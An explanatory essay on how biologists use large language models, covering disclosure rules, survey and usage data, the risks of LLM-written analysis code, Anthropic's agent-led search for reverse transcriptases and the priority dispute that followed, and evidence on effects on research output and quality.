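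Journals have to choose whether to make authors disclose all LLM use or only substantial help. A rule covering all use is easier to understand, but if nearly everyone uses LLMs, nearly every paper will include the same sentence about language editing, and readers will learn to skip it. A rule covering only substantial help would produce fewer and more useful statements, but authors would have to decide what is substantial, and no one could check their decision with detectors or word counts. Limiting the rule to data, analysis and newly written text seems better for readers, who could use the statements to decide what to check. It would also lower the share of papers that acknowledge an LLM, even if biologists used LLMs as much as before.

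## What biologists use language models for

An acknowledgment counted in Abrishami's 17% can mean that a language model corrected one sentence or that it did the analysis behind a paper's main result. The mathematics finding includes a separate share for substantial contributions, but Epoch AI's summary of the biology finding does not.

Acknowledgments don't always make clear how much a language model contributed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in four countries, acknowledges using Gemini and Claude for ideas, framing and some of the writing, and Claude Code to analyze the data. This is fairly detailed, but readers still can't tell from the three sentences whether Claude Code drew one chart or produced every number.

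Many journals already list which author did which of 14 standard tasks. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) propose adding a rating from 0 to 5 for how much AI contributed to each task. In their own paper, the ratings are highest for programming, preparing data and making figures, lower for writing and statistical analysis, and lower still for the research idea. They rated AI's contribution to supervision and raising money as zero.

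### From corrected sentences to whole analyses

Editing and translation usually have the least effect on a paper's results. Fixing the verb tenses in the hypothetical antibiotic paper, for example, doesn't change how well the enzyme breaks down the drug. But these uses can change the meaning of the text without the authors noticing. An LLM asked to make the prose more direct may turn "this amino acid may bind the drug" into "this amino acid binds the drug", and an author who isn't fluent in English may miss the difference.

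References invented by an LLM are embarrassing but easy to catch, because anyone can look them up. A missed paper can do more damage, because a literature search affects what researchers know when they plan their experiments. Suppose a group is studying an enzyme, and the LLM misses an article showing that enzymes of that type need zinc. The group might then test its enzyme without zinc and conclude that a working enzyme is inactive.

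On average, though, LLMs may broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors started writing with LLMs, they became 12% more likely to cite books, relative to non-users, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer. They did not start citing more famous work, although one would expect them to if LLMs mostly recommended papers that everyone already cites.

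Code written by an LLM can affect the results more directly, because a mistake in a script can change a number without producing an error message. Suppose the antibiotic group grows one mutant in ten wells containing the drug. Four wells reach a density of 0.8, the same as the unaltered bacterium, and six show no growth, so the average is 0.32. If the LLM's script treats zeros as missing readings and drops them, the average becomes 0.8, and the altered amino acid appears not to matter. Another researcher could find the error by reading the shared script, but not by reading a methods section in which the group wrote only that it averaged its readings.

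In that example, the biologists chose the analysis and the LLM only programmed it. An LLM doing data analysis may also choose the statistical test, decide which readings are outliers and interpret the results. A biologist who uploads a spreadsheet and asks which mutants differ from the original leaves the LLM to write the code and make several decisions that a reviewer might want to question.

Using LLMs for ideas is harder to place in this order, because a suggestion to alter a particular amino acid can't make the experiment come out wrong but could determine what the whole paper is about. In UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*, research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that searching for ideas with AI could concentrate research on popular topics. The citation results above are mildly reassuring, but they come from 2024 and earlier, and authors can cite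 a wide range of papers while all working on the same few questions.

Agents can combine all of these uses and call specialized tools such as AlphaFold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that Biomni, a biology agent that runs on Claude, analyzed gene activity in more than 336,000 cells from human embryonic tissue. Biomni confirmed known relationships between genes. It also identified proteins that nobody had connected with human embryonic development, though these remain leads until someone tests them. Longer runs are more likely to contain errors. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time will get all ten right in only about 82% of runs, unless it or a person catches the mistakes.

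### Evidence on the mix of uses

Kousha (2025) studied 1,759 papers from before September 2024 whose acknowledgments mention ChatGPT, and found that authors credited it with a fairly narrow set of academic tasks. This is the most direct evidence of what such acknowledgments mean, but the sample probably overrepresents writing. Authors who analyze data with an LLM tend to say so in the methods section, which Kousha's search didn't cover, and the papers predate agents such as Claude Code. Disclosures to BMJ journals from the same year also lean toward writing and hardly ever mention code.

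Surveys and product records include uses that authors never acknowledge. In early 2024, the research group Ithaka S+R surveyed 770 biomedical researchers, nearly all in the United States. Grammar was the most common use of generative AI. Of these researchers, 63% had tried it in their research, but only 7% used it regularly. Only about 3% of the biomedical researchers who received the survey answered it, so these figures may not represent biomedical researchers even in early 2024.

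In 2026, OpenAI published two studies of how scientists use ChatGPT. *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), from January, covers about 1.3 million people a week who discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT. According to Info Data's *Ma cosa chiedono gli scienziati all'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), the life sciences accounted for 17.6% of the research-level conversations, second only to computer and data science, and the most common request was for technical writing.

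The November study, by Liao and colleagues, covers far fewer people but shows how each of them used ChatGPT across many tasks. Its 1,819 scientists sent more than 580,000 messages, and more than two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas.

| What the LLM was for | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 31% | Biomedical researchers, 2024 | Ithaka S+R |
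| Extracting knowledge from the literature | 25% | Biomedical researchers, 2024 | Ithaka S+R |
| Drafting grant proposals | 10% | Biomedical researchers, 2024 | Ithaka S+R |
| Automated manuscript writing | 5% | Biomedical researchers, 2024 | Ithaka S+R |
| Technical writing | 20.5% | Conversations, January report | Info Data |
| Finding information | 11% | Conversations, January report | Info Data |
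| Doing or correcting calculations | 5.4% | Conversations, January report | Info Data |
| Translation | 3% | Conversations, January report | Info Data |
| Reading and writing | Over half | The average user's messages, November report | UA.News |
| Ideas | Over two-thirds | Users, November report | UA.News |

The last two rows are compatible because one is a share of messages and the other a share of people. The scientists sent about 320 messages each on average. If a single message about ideas was enough to count, the two-thirds would include anyone who asked for ideas only once. The result shows that asking an LLM for ideas is common among these scientists, but not that it makes up much of their use.

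The scientists whose ChatGPT messages OpenAI studied were postdoctoral researchers and faculty in many fields, not only biology, who had applied for free access to its newest models on a plan launched in July. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports two criticisms from outside researchers. People already interested in AI are more likely to apply for such a plan, and OpenAI protected users' privacy by sorting the messages with an automated tool without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the categories by hand. OpenAI also sells the product it was studying.

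The team also surveyed 251 scientists, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery, which suggests the sample was enthusiastic about AI. The respondents estimated that programming for research would take almost three times as long without AI, but about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers. Zhicheng Lin, who studies research practices at Yonsei University in South Korea, was surprised that the scientists used AI mostly to speed up and expand their research rather than to make their reports more accurate.

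None of these sources gives a breakdown of uses for biology preprints in 2026. Writing probably still accounts for many of the acknowledgments, as it did in 2024. The share involving code and analysis has probably grown since then, because agents that do this work are now much better and easier to use.

### Anthropic's search for reverse transcriptases

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a use that goes far beyond correcting sentences. The company announced on September 23 that it had set up its own biology laboratory and that Claude had discovered the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

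*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterized. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the opposite of the usual direction in cells. Some viruses need them to reproduce, and some bacteria use them to defend themselves against viruses. About 950 agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed these to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

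The agents processed about 210 million tokens, the word fragments LLMs use to handle text. That is only about 1,000 per enzyme, roughly enough for its DNA sequence and little else, so the agents probably left most of the sorting to ordinary programs and read closely only where something looked promising.

One agent found a short DNA sequence repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a neighboring gene of unknown function and the repeats, and it occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the agent identified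 the arrangement around it.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's biologists then went back to data from an experiment published in 2022, in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that a virus produced while infecting bacteria. The repeats had produced many small RNAs. When the team put the repeats into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, small RNAs appeared again. This is good evidence that cells copy the repeats into RNA. The team has not shown what the RNAs do, whether the supposed enzyme works, or whether it uses the RNAs to make DNA.

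Outside biologists were interested but cautious. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results very interesting but preliminary because they don't demonstrate gene editing or show how the system works. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift in the agents having to judge for themselves what was interesting, but added that most of the work lies between finding a pattern and turning it into useful knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Biologists with this background would know which family of enzymes was worth searching and which of the 20 reports to follow up.

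A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already made essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing the results and had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told elDiarioAR in an interview, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also disputes the comparison with CRISPR and considers the systems to be retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from an RNA template.

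Mestre sees two possible explanations. Information from his group may have entered Claude's training data, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more and guided the search more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second more plausible and says he has no proof of the first. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Mestre's work was unpublished, so this last point doesn't contradict him.

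The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, which is common in science and especially likely when the sequences are in public databases. If so, Mestre's work makes the agents look better as searchers, because in a day they picked out something a specialist had thought worth years of study, but it also makes the discovery less new. Anthropic's report did not include its exact prompts, and publishing them would help outsiders judge how much its scientists steered the search.

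The dispute may affect how biologists use LLMs. Mestre is giving up Claude for open-source models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools. In a count of acknowledgments, however, Anthropic's preprint and a future paper from Mestre's group that thanked Claude for help with its code would each count once.

### Effects on output and quality

Kusumegi's study, the main evidence on output for biology preprints, found a 53% increase in output among bioRxiv authors who began writing with LLMs, equivalent to posting about three preprints in a year instead of two. The increase was largest, at 89%, for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. For authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was between 24% and 46%, depending on the preprint server. This pattern is consistent with LLMs saving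 the most time for people who find writing in English hardest, though names and workplaces are only a crude guide to first language.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused the whole increase. They date each author's adoption from the first preprint whose abstract shows signs of LLM use. Someone who started using ChatGPT but posted nothing afterwards would never count as an adopter, and someone with several papers nearly finished would soon count as one. Some of the extra preprints may therefore come from authors who were entering a productive period anyway. More preprints also don't necessarily mean more research, since authors may be writing up smaller results or dividing the same work into more papers.

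To measure quality, the researchers checked which preprints posted since 2023 had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Longer sentences and words were associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of an LLM, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. The researchers found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for a machine learning conference.

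This shows that editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, not that LLM-assisted preprints are worse on average. Publication is also a rough measure of quality, because even the oldest of these preprints had only about 18 months to get through review. The data end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, so the effects today could be quite different. A later study by Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers in health informatics received no fewer citations than others.

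LLMs might also change who does the work. Bianchini and Coroama examined the contribution lists of 117,211 papers that *PLOS ONE* published from 2018 to 2025. In newly formed teams, the share of coauthors credited with writing was 3 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share credited with ideas was 2.7 points lower. For a team of seven, a 3-point drop means about one fewer writer for every five papers. The researchers couldn't tell which teams used LLMs. The changes were clearest in medicine and economics. In the nearly 13,000 papers in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, only one of eight measures showed any sign of change, and it was weak.

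### "Creeping normality" and the case for benefit

Ivan Jarić, a researcher at the Biology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, and colleagues worry more about how one use of LLMs leads to the next than about any single use. The Centre's *The “creeping normality” of large language models* (2026) summarizes their argument that scientists accept profound changes because each step is small, and that LLMs are becoming normal in the life sciences before scientists have agreed where to set limits. A biologist might start by letting an LLM fix the grammar, then have it rephrase paragraphs, then summarize the papers behind them, and finally explain what the results mean, without ever deciding to hand over the interpretation. Jarić warns that routine reliance on LLMs could reshape the foundations of scientific practice and culture.

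There is good evidence that researchers' AI habits have changed faster than the rules on AI use. In 2024 Ithaka S+R concluded that biomedical researchers had not yet settled on norms for generative AI, and that those norms would be much harder to change once constant use had established them. Two years later, many of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues used AI every day, while journals still disagreed about what authors should disclose.

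Rapid adoption alone doesn't show harm. Biologists also took up statistical software and spellcheckers gradually, without agreeing on limits first, and few would now give them up. Jarić's argument is stronger where LLMs take over work that teaches people to think. Bianchini and Coroama worry that young scientists could become more productive while missing the experience that develops scientific judgment. Such damage would be hard to see in paper or citation counts, at least for many years.

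Language editing may be the most valuable of these small steps for authors who aren't native English speakers. Journals expect good English, and biologists who can't write it easily have had to spend time or money that their competitors could put into research. Limiting LLMs to language editing might preserve much of this benefit while leaving interpretation to people, but Kusumegi's data can't show how much of the extra output came from editing alone.

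The same authors could also lose from the change. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution if polished prose no longer helps them tell good work from bad. A little-known biologist at a little-known university would then have a harder time getting a fair reading, despite writing better English.
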